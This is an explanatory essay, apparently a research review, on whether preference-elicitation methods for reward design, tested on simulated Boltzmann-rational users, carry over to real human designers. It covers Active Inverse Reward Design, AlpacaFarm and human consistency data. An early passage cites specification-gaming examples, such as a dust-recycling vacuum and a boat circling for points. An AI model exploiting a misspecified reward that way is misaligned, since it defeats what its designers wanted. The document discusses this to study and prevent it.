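# Do preference-elicitation results from simulated users hold for real reward designers?

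## How reward elicitation is tested on simulated designers

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour, such as the route a robot drives or the product a shopping program buys. The designer is the person whose judgements determine that rule. Choosing the rule is harder than it looks because the agent will maximise whatever the rule scores, including in situations the designer never pictured.

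*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) collects some of the standard examples of misspecified objectives. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dust can spit the dust out and collect it again. A boat in a racing game can circle on the spot picking up points and never finish the race. The paper's own example is a robot whose engineer, Alice, expects it to cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The reward doesn't cover lava, because there was none where she tested, so a robot that later meets some may drive straight into it. Her reward was right for every place she tested, but it has no sensible value for a terrain she never thought of.

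The true reward is what Alice wants but cannot write down in full, so she writes or chooses a proxy reward instead. The two can agree perfectly in the places where she tests and differ elsewhere.

One approach is to ask designers questions instead of having them write the whole reward function. Each question, called a query, might ask which of two routes is better, or which of five reward functions the designer would rather their robot had. A program then infers the reward function that best explains the answers. Researchers who build these methods generally do so on the assumption that people are much better at judging behaviour than at writing reward functions.

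Methods like this are usually judged by regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If the best flight available is worth 40 points by the designer's real standards, and the program books one worth 31 because it has learned those standards imperfectly, the regret is 9. Computing regret requires the true reward, but these methods exist because no real designer can write it down.

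Researchers usually replace the designer with a simulated user, a short program that answers queries according to a true reward made up by the experimenter. The learning method sees only the answers. Because the experimenter knows the true reward, they can compare it with what the method learned. A simulated user can also provide many answers for free. An experiment with 20 queries, repeated 100 times, takes 2,000 answers for each method being compared, and few designers would answer that many. Whether gains measured this way hold for people depends a good deal on how the simulated user picks its answers.

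### The choice rule

Nearly always it picks them by one formula. A Boltzmann-rational chooser takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(beta × reward of that option). With only two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (reward of A − reward of B)))

which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Beta, also called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the chooser finds the better option. At zero every answer is a coin toss, and at large values there are almost no errors.

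With beta at 0.5 and a difference of 2 points, the exponent is −1 and the simulated user picks the better option 73% of the time. With a difference of 6 points, the exponent is −3 and that share rises to 95%. The table gives the share of correct answers for a few other settings.

| Reward difference | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 55% | 73% | 98% |
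| 6 | 65% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The Boltzmann rule produces many mistakes when options are close in value and few when they are far apart, which is roughly what one would expect of a person. But it also makes the strong assumption that the chooser has valued every option exactly before any randomness comes in. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes this as a limitation, because a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the reward function perfectly, so the model does not respect the bounded rationality of humans. A Boltzmann designer never overlooks anything, and its mistakes come only from a random draw made independently for each choice.

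### From an answer to a belief, and from a belief to a query

The program uses the same formula to infer the true reward from the designer's answers, through Bayesian updating. It starts with a set of candidate true rewards and a probability for each. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a designer with that true reward would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

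Suppose two candidates are equally likely at the start and beta is 0.5. Under the first candidate, route A beats route B by 2 points. Under the second, B beats A by 6. The designer answers "A". That answer had a 73% chance under the first candidate and about 5% under the second, so belief in the first rises from 50% to 94%. If she had answered "B", the chances would have been 27% and 95%, and belief in the first would have dropped to 22%. Her "A" moves the belief further than a "B" would have, because "A" would be a very unlikely slip if the second candidate were true. For a 6-point gap, beta determines how unlikely that slip is.

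Some queries reveal more about the designer's reward than others, and a method can choose among them by expected information gain, which is calculated from entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. A query's expected information gain is the entropy of the designer's answer before it is given, minus the average entropy the answer would still have if the true reward were known. In the example with the two routes, the gain is about 0.41 bits, out of the one bit needed to identify the true reward.

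The subtraction screens out queries whose answers are unpredictable but uninformative. Suppose both candidates rate the two routes as exactly equal. The designer's answer is then a coin toss under either candidate and would teach the program nothing, yet a rule that looked only for unpredictable answers would favor this query. Subtracting the noise brings its gain to zero. A query on which both candidates agree that A is better by 6 points also scores zero, since the answer cannot tell them apart. A query scores well when the candidates disagree and the answer is nearly certain under each. That near-certainty comes from the choice formula, and whether a real person would find such a query easy is a separate question.

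### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this machinery to the act of writing a reward function. They proposed that a robot should read the designer's proxy as evidence about the true reward, gathered in one particular place, and should not take it as the definition of the task. Their assumption is that a designer tends to pick a proxy that leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment where she tests it. In symbols, the probability that she picks a given proxy is proportional to

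exp(beta × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment)

This is the Boltzmann rule with reward functions as the options. Inverting it gives a probability for every candidate true reward. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce identical behaviour on a map with no lava, so Alice's proxy is no evidence for one over the other. The robot is left uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner avoids it.

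No person designed the proxy rewards in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' evaluation. The researchers drew them at random in the simpler conditions and fixed the values themselves in the harder ones (+1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass). They described their model of designer error as relatively simple, noted that it carries implicit assumptions such as independent errors, and listed systematic errors and studies with human subjects as future work. They also expected follow-up queries to the designer to be key to dealing with badly specified objectives, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

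### Active Inverse Reward Design

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues built the follow-up queries in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). The paper is a good running example because it is about designers choosing reward functions and its appendix describes exactly how they simulated the designer.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains its method with an example that differs between versions of the paper. In one version, a program learns to book flights for Alice. It trains on one list of flights and later has to choose from lists it has never seen. Suppose the best flight on the training list leaves at noon. Any reward function that picks the noon flight looks equally good on that list, however it scores overnight flights, so training doesn't reveal that Alice dislikes them. If the program asks her to compare two reward functions that both book poor flights, one of them overnight,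 her choice reveals the dislike.

The other version of the example uses groceries and gives more detail. Alice wants her robot to buy healthy food. She rewards vitamin A and penalises fat, so the robot buys carrots. Then the shop starts stocking an energy bar that contains vitamin A and also maltodextrin, an ingredient she considers unhealthy but forgot to penalise. Plain inverse reward design can infer that she prefers vitamin A to fat, since otherwise she would have steered the robot to eggs. It can infer very little about maltodextrin, because carrots were the best choice under a wide range of weights for it. The program then asks her to choose between two bad reward functions, one that would make the robot buy cake and one that would make it buy eggs. She picks the one that leads to eggs, the program infers that maltodextrin is worse than fat, and the robot doesn't buy the energy bar.

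Comparing pairs of reward functions until the whole ranking is known can reveal more than asking for the best one. If a designer never errs and has five reward functions to compare, asking for the best has five possible outcomes, while finding the whole ranking can have 120. Most of the extra information concerns options that nobody would want to deploy, but that information helps when the environment changes and a combination appears that was absent in training.

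Mindermann and colleagues designed two types of query. A discrete query is a small set of complete reward functions, from which the designer picks the one she likes best after seeing the behaviour each produces. A feature query leaves a few of the reward function's weights free and fixes the rest. The designer sets the free weights, perhaps with a slider for each, while watching how the behaviour changes. Each answer to a feature query gives more information, but the query takes more computing. With one free weight that can take nine values, she is in effect choosing among nine reward functions.

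A pool of 100 reward functions yields about 75 million possible sets of five, too many to search by brute force for the best discrete query. The program therefore builds the set greedily. It starts with one reward function and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the expected information gain until the set is full, which takes around 500 evaluations.

### What the experiments found

Mindermann and colleagues tested this in two domains. In the shopping domain, the agent makes a single decision, choosing one of 100 products (or flights), each described by 20 numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. The other domain, Chilly World, is a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 scattered objects, each with a temperature. The agent has 20 steps to get near the hot objects and away from the cold ones, and the true reward is the list of temperatures.

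The designer answered queries about only one training environment. After each of 20 queries, the experimenters averaged the candidate rewards, weighting each by the current belief. The agent then planned with this average reward in 100 test environments it had not seen, and the experimenters measured the regret. They averaged the results over 100 runs. They also tracked the entropy of the belief to measure the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

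The paper reports the gains as curves and in words, without a headline percentage. The first finding was about query size when the program picked its queries at random. Small queries overtook plain inverse reward design, in which the simulated designer chose 20 times from a list of 10,000 reward functions, after as few as five queries. Large queries did better at the start because a long list quickly reveals what is best in the training environment. After that, a long list reveals little more, and targeted comparisons of second-rate options become more informative.

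Choosing queries by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and better than plain inverse reward design. The advantage grew as the session went on, presumably because a random query becomes less likely to address the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy search matched a search over 10,000 random queries with less computation. For feature queries, using information gain to choose which weight to free also gave good results, and tuning the fixed weights as well gave the best ones. In some cases the program recovered the true reward exactly.

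These gains are real within the simulation. The comparison with random queries is also fair within it, because both methods used the same simulated designer and updating rule.

### What matched by construction

However, the simulated designer matched the method's assumptions. Mindermann and colleagues generated the designer's answers from the choice formula above, and the program used the same formula to interpret them, with beta set to 0.5 in both cases. They drew the true reward uniformly from the set of candidates, and the program began with a uniform belief over that same set, so the true reward was always among the candidates and the starting belief was correct.

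Two more matches follow from the formula. First, the simulated designer scored every reward function by the average true reward of the behaviour it would produce. The simulated designer could look up this average, while a real designer has to watch the behaviour and form a view. Second, each answer was drawn independently, so errors had no pattern. A mistake on one comparison did not make the same mistake more likely on a similar one, and enough further queries would outweigh it.

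I don't think—rather, there is nothing improper in any of this.

A simulated designer who errs exactly as the method's formula prescribes is the natural choice for a first test of an algorithm. If picking queries by information gain could not beat random queries when every assumption was true, there would be no point in trying it on people. But the result shows only what the method gains when those assumptions hold. A method that uses the formula both to select queries and to interpret the answers depends on it more than one that asks at random and uses the formula only for interpretation.

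How reliable a simulated designer is at a beta of 0.5 depends on the scale of the rewards. The weights in these experiments ran from −9 to 9, over 20 features. A rough calculation from those settings gives an average difference of about 26 points between two randomly chosen products in the shopping domain. At that scale, a simulated designer choosing between two random products would pick the worse one only about 3 times in 100. The program may well select queries whose options are closer in reward, which would make errors more common. Still, the simulated designer could be much more reliable than a beta of 0.5 suggests, and only measurements on people can show how reliable real people are.

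Outside a simulation, the right value of beta isn't known in advance. Mindermann and colleagues write in their appendix that it may need to be tuned to data from the application. A value that is too low wastes information because the program gives reliable answers too little weight, while one that is too high can make the program overfit to the designer's mistakes.

One experiment gives some indication of what happens when an assumption fails. The true reward was quadratic, so combinations of features mattered as well as single features, but in one condition the program assumed it was linear. The program became confident, with low entropy, while regret stayed high. This shows that a program can be confident even when its assumptions are false, though it isn't direct evidence about human error, because the false assumption concerned the form of the reward rather than the designer.

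### The authors' caveats

Mindermann and colleagues found that larger discrete queries led to much less total regret over a whole session than smaller ones. They cautioned that they had "unrealistically assumed" that larger queries do not lower the quality of human answers.

The assumption is that beta stays constant as the list gets longer. A simulated designer still errs more often on a longer list, but only because there are more wrong options to pick. At beta 0.5, with one option better than each of the others by 6 points, the simulated designer finds it 95% of the time in a pair, 69% of the time among ten and 29% of the time among fifty. The program accounts for these extra errors exactly. A person faced with fifty reward functions may also skim, tire, or settle for the first one that looks decent. Accuracy then falls more steeply than the formula predicts, and the program does not account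 for the difference.

The authors had the same worry about discrete queries in general. If two reward functions differ on many features, some differences will favour one and some the other, and it can be hard to say which is better overall. Feature queries were partly an answer to this. In their closing section, the authors said they had established the benefits only under a simulated human model and would like to run user studies to measure how accurately real designers answer each type of query. The studies would also test their working hypothesis that people choose more accurately from a small set than from a large one.

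### The same set-up since

Later work applied the approach to other parts of the designer's work. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses information gain to choose test environments. The program proposes the environment in which the designer's next proxy is expected to reveal the most about the true reward. To estimate this, it needs a formula for how the designer would respond there, so the method again includes a model of the designer.

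Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, reran the 2018 method on a 12 by 12 grid as a baseline for a variant that asks about several environments at once. The original method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 queries but never fully found the true reward, which he attributes to its reliance on a single training environment. He used one of the less compute-intensive ways of selecting queries, and this is a small single-author project, so it should not count for much against the original results. But it suggests that even between simulations, the size of the gain depends on the details of the setup. His variant also used simulated answers, though he acknowledges that a human does not know the true reward function either and would find it very hard to judge a reward function by its weights alone.

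Simulated users are still standard in 2026, increasingly alongside real participants. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which studies preferences over moral dilemmas and films, complements its experiments on people with 50 synthetic participants for each topic. Each synthetic participant places fixed weights on two or three dimensions and no weight on the rest.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that carries a cup or a utensil across a cluttered surface. The arm learns first from demonstrations, which may have neglected some feature of the task, such as the distance to a person standing nearby. The program then asks about pairs of movements, interprets the answers with a Bradley-Terry model and picks its queries by information gain. Its new element is the starting belief, which discards the demonstrations' apparent evidence about the neglected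 features so that the first queries target them. In simulation, the largest advantage over the standard method was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration. Averaged over all 20 configurations, the advantage was 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten.

The simulated human in that work again answers according to the model that the program uses for inference, which now also covers attention. In some conditions, the robot tells the human which features to focus on. Merker and colleagues represent this by setting beta to zero for every other feature, both in the program's interpretation and in the simulated human. A simulated human told to focus on the distance to the person therefore completely ignores whether the cup is upright.

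## Three views on whether simulated gains carry over

Researchers disagree about how well results from simulated designers hold for real ones, partly because they have different results in mind. Suppose that after 20 simulated queries, a method that picks its queries by information gain has a regret of 2, and one that picks them at random has a regret of 5. If the figures with real designers were 6 and 9, both methods would do much worse than in simulation, but the advantage of 3 points would remain. If they were 6 and 6.5, the information-gain method would still rank first, but its advantage would shrink to half a point. If they were 7 and 6, the random method would rank first.

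Someone choosing between the two methods only needs to know which ranks higher. To decide whether the better one is worth extra computing or a longer session, they need to know how much better it is. Before letting a robot act on the learned reward, they need to know the absolute performance.

A simulator for a different task shows how these can differ. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models in place of the crowdworkers who judge which of two replies to an instruction is better. They trained the same methods once on simulated judgements and once on human ones, then measured how often judges of the same kind preferred each method's replies to those of a fixed reference model. The leads in the table are calculated by subtraction from the published win rates.

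| Method | Win rate, simulated | Win rate, human | Lead over starting model, simulated | Lead over starting model, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning on a learned reward) | 46.8% | 55.1% | 10.1 | 10.8 |
| Picking the best of 1,024 replies by learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Expert iteration (further training on such best replies) | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
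| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% | – | – |
| Binary FeedME (further training on preferred replies) | 36.6% | 37.9% | −0.1 | −6.4 |

These five rank in the same order in both columns, but their absolute scores and some of their leads differ. PPO's lead barely changed, expert iteration lost most of its lead, and Binary FeedME went from a tie with the starting model to a clear loss. Each win rate has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points, so some of these shifts may be noise.

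Across all eleven systems in the comparison, the rank correlation was 0.98. That figure is a little inflated, because the systems range from a raw language model that people preferred 6.5% of the time to GPT-4 at 69.8%, and almost any judge would put those two in the right order. Among the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94. The only disagreement in that group was over the order of two close competitors. The simulated judges preferred a model trained on 52,000 demonstrations to one trained on 10,000, while people preferred the one trained on 10,000.

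A ranking can also depend on when the session ends. In the 2018 experiments on reward designers, small queries did worse than large ones at first but did better later. If real designers give noisier answers, that change could well come later, and someone who planned to stop early would then pick the wrong query size.

### Simulation as a sufficient guide

The most favourable view of simulation is that it is good enough for comparing methods, even if it predicts their absolute performance badly. Researchers more often imply this view by how they run experiments than defend it explicitly, but there is a good case for it.

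The main argument for simulated users is that their true reward is known, and regret can't be computed without it. An experimenter can ask a real designer whether she is satisfied with the robot, but her answer relies on the same fallible judgement that the method is meant to work around.

Simulated designers also let researchers test several methods on the same designer without one test affecting the next. A person who answers 20 queries for one method may learn something about her own preferences before the other method starts. Testing each method on different people avoids this, but then differences between people get mixed up with differences between methods. A simulated designer can start each test afresh with the same true reward.

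Simulated judgements also cost Dubois and colleagues $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of the human price. They paid $3,000 for human judgements on one set of training pairs and $242 for each model they evaluated with people.

Simulated experiments take few resources, so researchers can change one thing at a time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* tested query size separately from query selection. It normally used a million candidate true rewards and calculated the belief over them exactly, so that errors from approximate inference would not affect the comparison. For the comparison of query sizes, it used only 10,000 candidates because plain inverse reward design required too much computation to run exactly on the full set.

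Flaws in the simulated designer also affect both methods in a comparison, so they may cancel out. They do so less reliably when only one method uses the choice formula to pick its queries.

### The maximum-entropy derivation

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula from a modest assumption about people, so the formula is not arbitrary. The derivation starts from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The paper formalizes this by assuming that a person's average reward equals the best available reward minus some shortfall, ε.

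Many patterns of choice meet that condition. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 8 and 4 points, and a designer's choices average 9, so ε is 1. Here are three patterns with that average.

| Pattern of choice | 10-point route | 8-point route | 4-point route | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first route she sees that is worth at least 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 bits |
| Usually finds the best route, but sometimes misreads the map badly | 83% | 0% | 17% | 0.65 bits |
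| Boltzmann, with beta about 0.375 | 63% | 30% | 7% | 1.20 bits |

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing among such patterns. It picks the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that any other would build in information about the person that nobody has. Write p(i) for the probability of choosing option i and r(i) for its reward. The problem is then to maximise

−Σ p(i) log p(i)

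while the average reward, Σ p(i) r(i), equals the best reward minus ε, and the probabilities sum to one. The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each condition, beta for the average and λ for the sum, and set the derivative for each p(i) to zero:

−log p(i) − 1 + beta × r(i) + λ = 0

Solving for p(i) gives a probability proportional to exp(beta × r(i)), which is the Boltzmann rule. Beta takes the value that gives the required average. It grows without limit as ε shrinks towards zero, and it is zero when the person does no better than picking at random, which in the example means an average of 7.33 points.

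This is a reasonable default when the average shortfall is all one knows about a person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. The person in the top row of the table is closer to what Simon had in mind and never takes the 4-point route, while the Boltzmann chooser takes it 7% of the time. If an experimenter learns that people rarely pick the worst option, then under the principle the experimenter must add that fact as another condition, which changes the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats the maximum-entropy justification but cautions that people may be less coherent than such models assume.

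The derivation contributes even less for queries with two options, because the average alone fixes both probabilities and entropy has no effect. The learning programs add the assumption that a single beta holds across all pairs. With beta at 0.5, a designer comparing options 2 points apart loses 0.54 points on average, and one comparing options 6 points apart loses 0.28. A person whose average shortfall stayed at 0.54 for both pairs would need a beta of about 0.39 for the wider one. Both patterns are compatible with satisficing, and only data can show which is closer to the truth.

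The derivation also assumes that the person has a fixed reward for every option, since otherwise the average would have no meaning. It covers one choice at a time, so to combine several answers, Jeon and colleagues multiply the answers' probabilities, which is valid if the answers are independent once the reward is known.

### A second route to the same formula

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula differently. His central condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the difference in their values, not on the other options. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If better options must also get higher probabilities, only an exponential function of the value difference always satisfies this.

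That argument needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with only two, any rule works if it favours the better option more strongly as the gap between them widens. So neither derivation determines the form of the rule for pairwise comparisons, a very common kind of query. He also proposes his conditions as a standard for how artificial agents should choose, not as a description of how people do.

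The independence condition gives odd results in one known case. Pitis imagines a choice among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the distinct reply 9%. Reward functions could cause a similar problem, because many of them lead to the same behaviour. If four of the five reward functions in a query would book the noon flight and the fifth would book an equally good evening one, a simulated designer chooses noon 80% of the time. A person who looks only at the flights may see two options and choose noon about half the time.

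The formula can still be useful for comparing methods, but the argument for plain simulation depends on how people actually answer, and the derivations can't supply that information. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that if the robot's model of the human is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Simulation fitted to human data

A natural response is to keep the simulated users but make their errors resemble those of real people. In *AlpacaFarm*, for example, the simulated judges had to match both human judgements and their variability.

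Dubois and colleagues first tried a single GPT-4 prompt as a simulated judge. Its answers matched the majority of three human judges 65% of the time, about as often as another human's did (66%). But its judgements varied far too little, scoring 0.1 on a measure of variability where people scored 0.35. The researchers therefore built a pool of 13 simulated judges from different models and prompts, and for training they also reversed 25% of the answers at random. The pool scored 0.26 without the reversals and 0.43 with them.

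The extra noise changed the conclusions about methods. With human judgements, training a model harder against the learned reward improved its replies up to a point and then made them worse. The noisy pool reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 judge did not. With that judge, picking the best of 1,024 replies also looked much better than PPO, an advantage that human judgements did not show. A simulator can therefore agree well with people on individual answers and still lead to wrong conclusions about methods.

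This is only somewhat encouraging for fitted simulators. The human judges were the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time, so the human data overrepresents people who agree with the researchers. The random reversals match how much people vary but not which questions they get wrong. Every method also learned from pairs drawn from the same fixed set of instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods that choose their own queries, where errors on particular kinds of question could matter much more.

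A deeper problem with fitting errors to people is that someone has to know what counts as an error. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider two ways to improve on the Boltzmann model. One is to program in a list of known biases, which fails if the list leaves out something important. The other is to learn people's biases and preferences together from their behaviour. But they cite earlier work showing that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even when simpler explanations are favoured.

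In the Boltzmann formula, for example, flipping the signs of both beta and every reward leaves their product unchanged, and so every choice probability too. Choices therefore can't distinguish a person who usually picks what she likes from one who dislikes the same things and usually picks what she likes least. Common sense rules out the second interpretation. Even with the sign settled, choices determine only the product of beta and the scale of the rewards, as Pitis notes, so a fitted beta means little until someone fixes that scale.

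Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by giving participants a reward to pursue, such as a payment for each correct choice, because the experimenters then know which answers are mistakes. But participants are then no longer working out what they want, which is a large part of a reward designer's job.

### Doubts about the fixed reward

Critics doubt that people's answers reflect a fixed reward plus noise. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic.

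They call feedback personal because personality and prior knowledge affect what someone can judge. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice who can't could still evaluate someone else's attempt competently with the right interface. Context includes the setting and its social norms, so a doctor may examine a system's output more carefully than someone using an assistant on a phone. Feedback is dynamic because people learn during a session, and their energy and motivation change.

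Their paper is a position paper with 18 research questions and no experiment, so it doesn't show how large any of these effects are. Much of it is also compatible with fitted simulation. For example, a model could use a different beta for each person and setting, and lower it as the person tires. Lindner and El-Assady hope that better models will let researchers benchmark methods in more realistic simulations without a user study for every small change. They criticise B-Pref, an existing benchmark whose simulated users make several kinds of systematic mistake, because those mistakes are based on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases.

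The harder case is a designer whose preferences change because of the queries. Alice may never have thought about overnight flights until the program shows her one, and by the end of the session she may care about them a great deal. Her answers then don't all reflect a single true reward, and it isn't obvious which reward the experimenter should use to calculate regret.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that those preferences may be incomplete. Alice may be unable to rank a robot that wastes food against one that disturbs the neighbours. A small improvement to either robot may then not be enough to make her prefer it, as it should be if she thought the two were equally bad.

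In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument most directly, about the human judgements that developers use to train language models. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because the person has no opinion but answers anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other answers express a preference that the person formed on the spot. These carry some information, but it depends on what the question brought to mind. In choice experiments, some people pick A over B but then rate B higher, and some choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

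The program treats answers as evidence even when there is no preference behind them, which can seriously distort the inference. In the earlier example, route A is better by 2 points under one candidate, and route B is better by 6 under the other. Suppose Alice has no preference, so she answers "A" once and "B" once. With beta at 0.5, the program ends up 81% confident that A is better by 2 points, because mixed answers are more likely when the gap is small.

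Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer noise model, with extra parameters for each person and each question, would not handle this, because different kinds of bad answer need different remedies. A non-attitude calls for discarding the answer or giving it less weight, a constructed preference calls for a better question, and a misread task calls for fixing the task. A researcher can't tell these apart from a single noise term. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer models are available, and that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be sensible to treat that as a weak preference for A. But they also report that in existing datasets the inconsistency leans in one direction, so averaging would not remove it.

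I find this persuasive for questions about values, but less so as a claim about every query a reward designer might face. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that stable preferences probably lie behind many judgements, particularly when one option is clearly better. A designer has a real preference about whether the robot should drive into lava, but it is less clear that she has one between two mediocre shopping robots. Active inverse reward design gets much of its advantage from comparisons between second-rate options like these.

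### What evidence could settle

The views make different predictions, and experiments can test them.

- How often do people repeat their answers? If answers are independent and beta is 0.5, a person should give the same answer twice 61% of the time when the options are 2 points apart, and 91% of the time when they are 6 points apart. If agreement doesn't rise with the gap like this, the formula is wrong about people.

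- Do mistakes recur on similar queries? If they do, more queries will not average them out, and a simulator with independent errors will be too optimistic.

- Is there a reward underneath the answers? Adding 2 points to one of two equally good options should raise the share of people choosing it from 50% to 73% at the same beta. If people stay evenly split after improvements that they agree are improvements, a fixed reward with Boltzmann noise is the wrong description.

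- How much regret does a wrong model of the designer cause, and is the damage worse for methods that use the model to select queries? Equal damage would leave the advantage intact. Unequal damage could reverse the ranking.

- Do people make more mistakes on queries chosen for their information than the formula predicts? If so, simulations overstate the benefit of choosing them.

- Does a simulator fitted to some people predict how methods compare for other people, on tasks it was not fitted to? Success would support fitted simulation even if its model of the mind were crude.

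- When researchers run the same methods on simulated and real designers, do the ranking, the size of the advantage and the absolute regret each survive?

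## How consistently people judge pairs, rankings and ratings

With beta at 0.5, a simulated designer comparing two routes 2 points apart repeats her answer 61% of the time. Measuring this for a real person requires asking the same question twice, which researchers seldom do. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on natural language processing, a field that relies heavily on human labels, and found that studies rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. Researchers usually report how often annotators agree with each other, which can be a poor substitute.

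### Three measures of consistency

Test-retest agreement is how often one person gives the same answer to the same query on two occasions. It comes closest to what a simulation needs, because beta describes the reliability of one designer. But it measures stability, not correctness, so a designer who overlooks the lava every time scores 100%. The interval between sessions also matters, because she may remember her answer after ten minutes or want something different after a month.

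Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same answer to the same query. A company needs to know this if it pools the judgements of hundreds of people into one reward function. For a single designer it is hard to interpret, because Alice and Bob can each answer consistently and still disagree if Bob likes overnight flights and Alice doesn't.

A person's answers are transitive if, whenever she picks A over B and B over C, she also picks A over C. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes using transitivity to check annotators without a second session. His own calculations show that this check can be weak. Three items make three pairs, and without ties there are eight possible sets of answers, only two of which are circular. Someone tossing a coin therefore passes 75% of the time, and Amidei concludes that the measure doesn't suit forced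 choices. With ties allowed, random answers pass 48% of the time.

Transitive answers can also be wrong. A designer who always picks the shorter route answers transitively even if length is what she cares about least. Amidei cautions that a very general criterion, such as overall quality, can produce cycles because people judge different pairs on different aspects. The question "Which behaviour is better?" is just as general, so it may produce cycles for the same reason.

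*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how far the first two measures can diverge. Eight people rated how alike two chatbot replies were on a five-point scale, and each person saw three of the pairs again at least a dozen items later, with the replies in reverse order. For similarity of meaning, they repeated their exact rating in 19 of 24 cases and differed by one point in the other five. Yet they agreed with one another less on meaning than on any other aspect, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judged by that figure alone, these people would have seemed much less reliable than they were, although 24 repeats is very few and the delay was short enough for some of them to remember their first rating.

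### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a repeat measurement of real preferences. The study tested whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants chose queries from their own ChatGPT histories and saw two replies to each, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. They compared the replies on a five-step scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

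Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons (58.6%) where they had first called one reply slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 (73.9%) where they had called one much better.

Agreement of 74% on strong preferences seems low, given that these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Agreement was higher when the gap was wider, as the Boltzmann rule predicts, but the samples are small enough that a difference of 15 points would turn up by chance about one time in six. A standard 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 78%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the 75 comparisons came from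 only ten people. Because of this result, the researchers left out slight preferences when they tested their reward model.

Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own repeat experiments on four language tasks and found a similar level of inconsistency, with annotators contradicting themselves about 25% of the time.

### From agreement to an error rate

Simulations need an error rate, and a simple conversion gives one. Suppose that one of the two options is really better and that a person picks the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. She gives the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times, so

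agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

With e at 0.2 this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An agreement of 68% therefore implies that 20% of individual answers are wrong. Turned round, the formula is

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The table shows it applied to the three-day repeats. The last column gives the reward difference at which a simulated designer with a beta of 0.5 would make errors at the same rate.

| First answer | Agreement | Implied error per answer | Equivalent reward difference |
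|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 29% | 1.8 points |
| Much better | 73.9% | 15% | 3.4 points |
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 2.8 points |

In the shopping simulation from 2018, the simulated designer would pick the worse of two random products about 3 times in 100. If the conversion is right, the human participants were far less reliable, even when they had called one reply much better. But the tasks are very different, and the conversion rests on two assumptions that probably don't hold.

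The first assumption is that errors are equally likely on every item. The table suggests otherwise, and in that case the assumption makes the estimated error rate too low. Suppose the participants had answered 36% of the items correctly every time and tossed a coin on the other 64%. Agreement would still be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68, but they would pick the worse option 32% of the time. Among people who do no worse than chance on any item, an agreement of 68% fits any average error from 20% to 32%.

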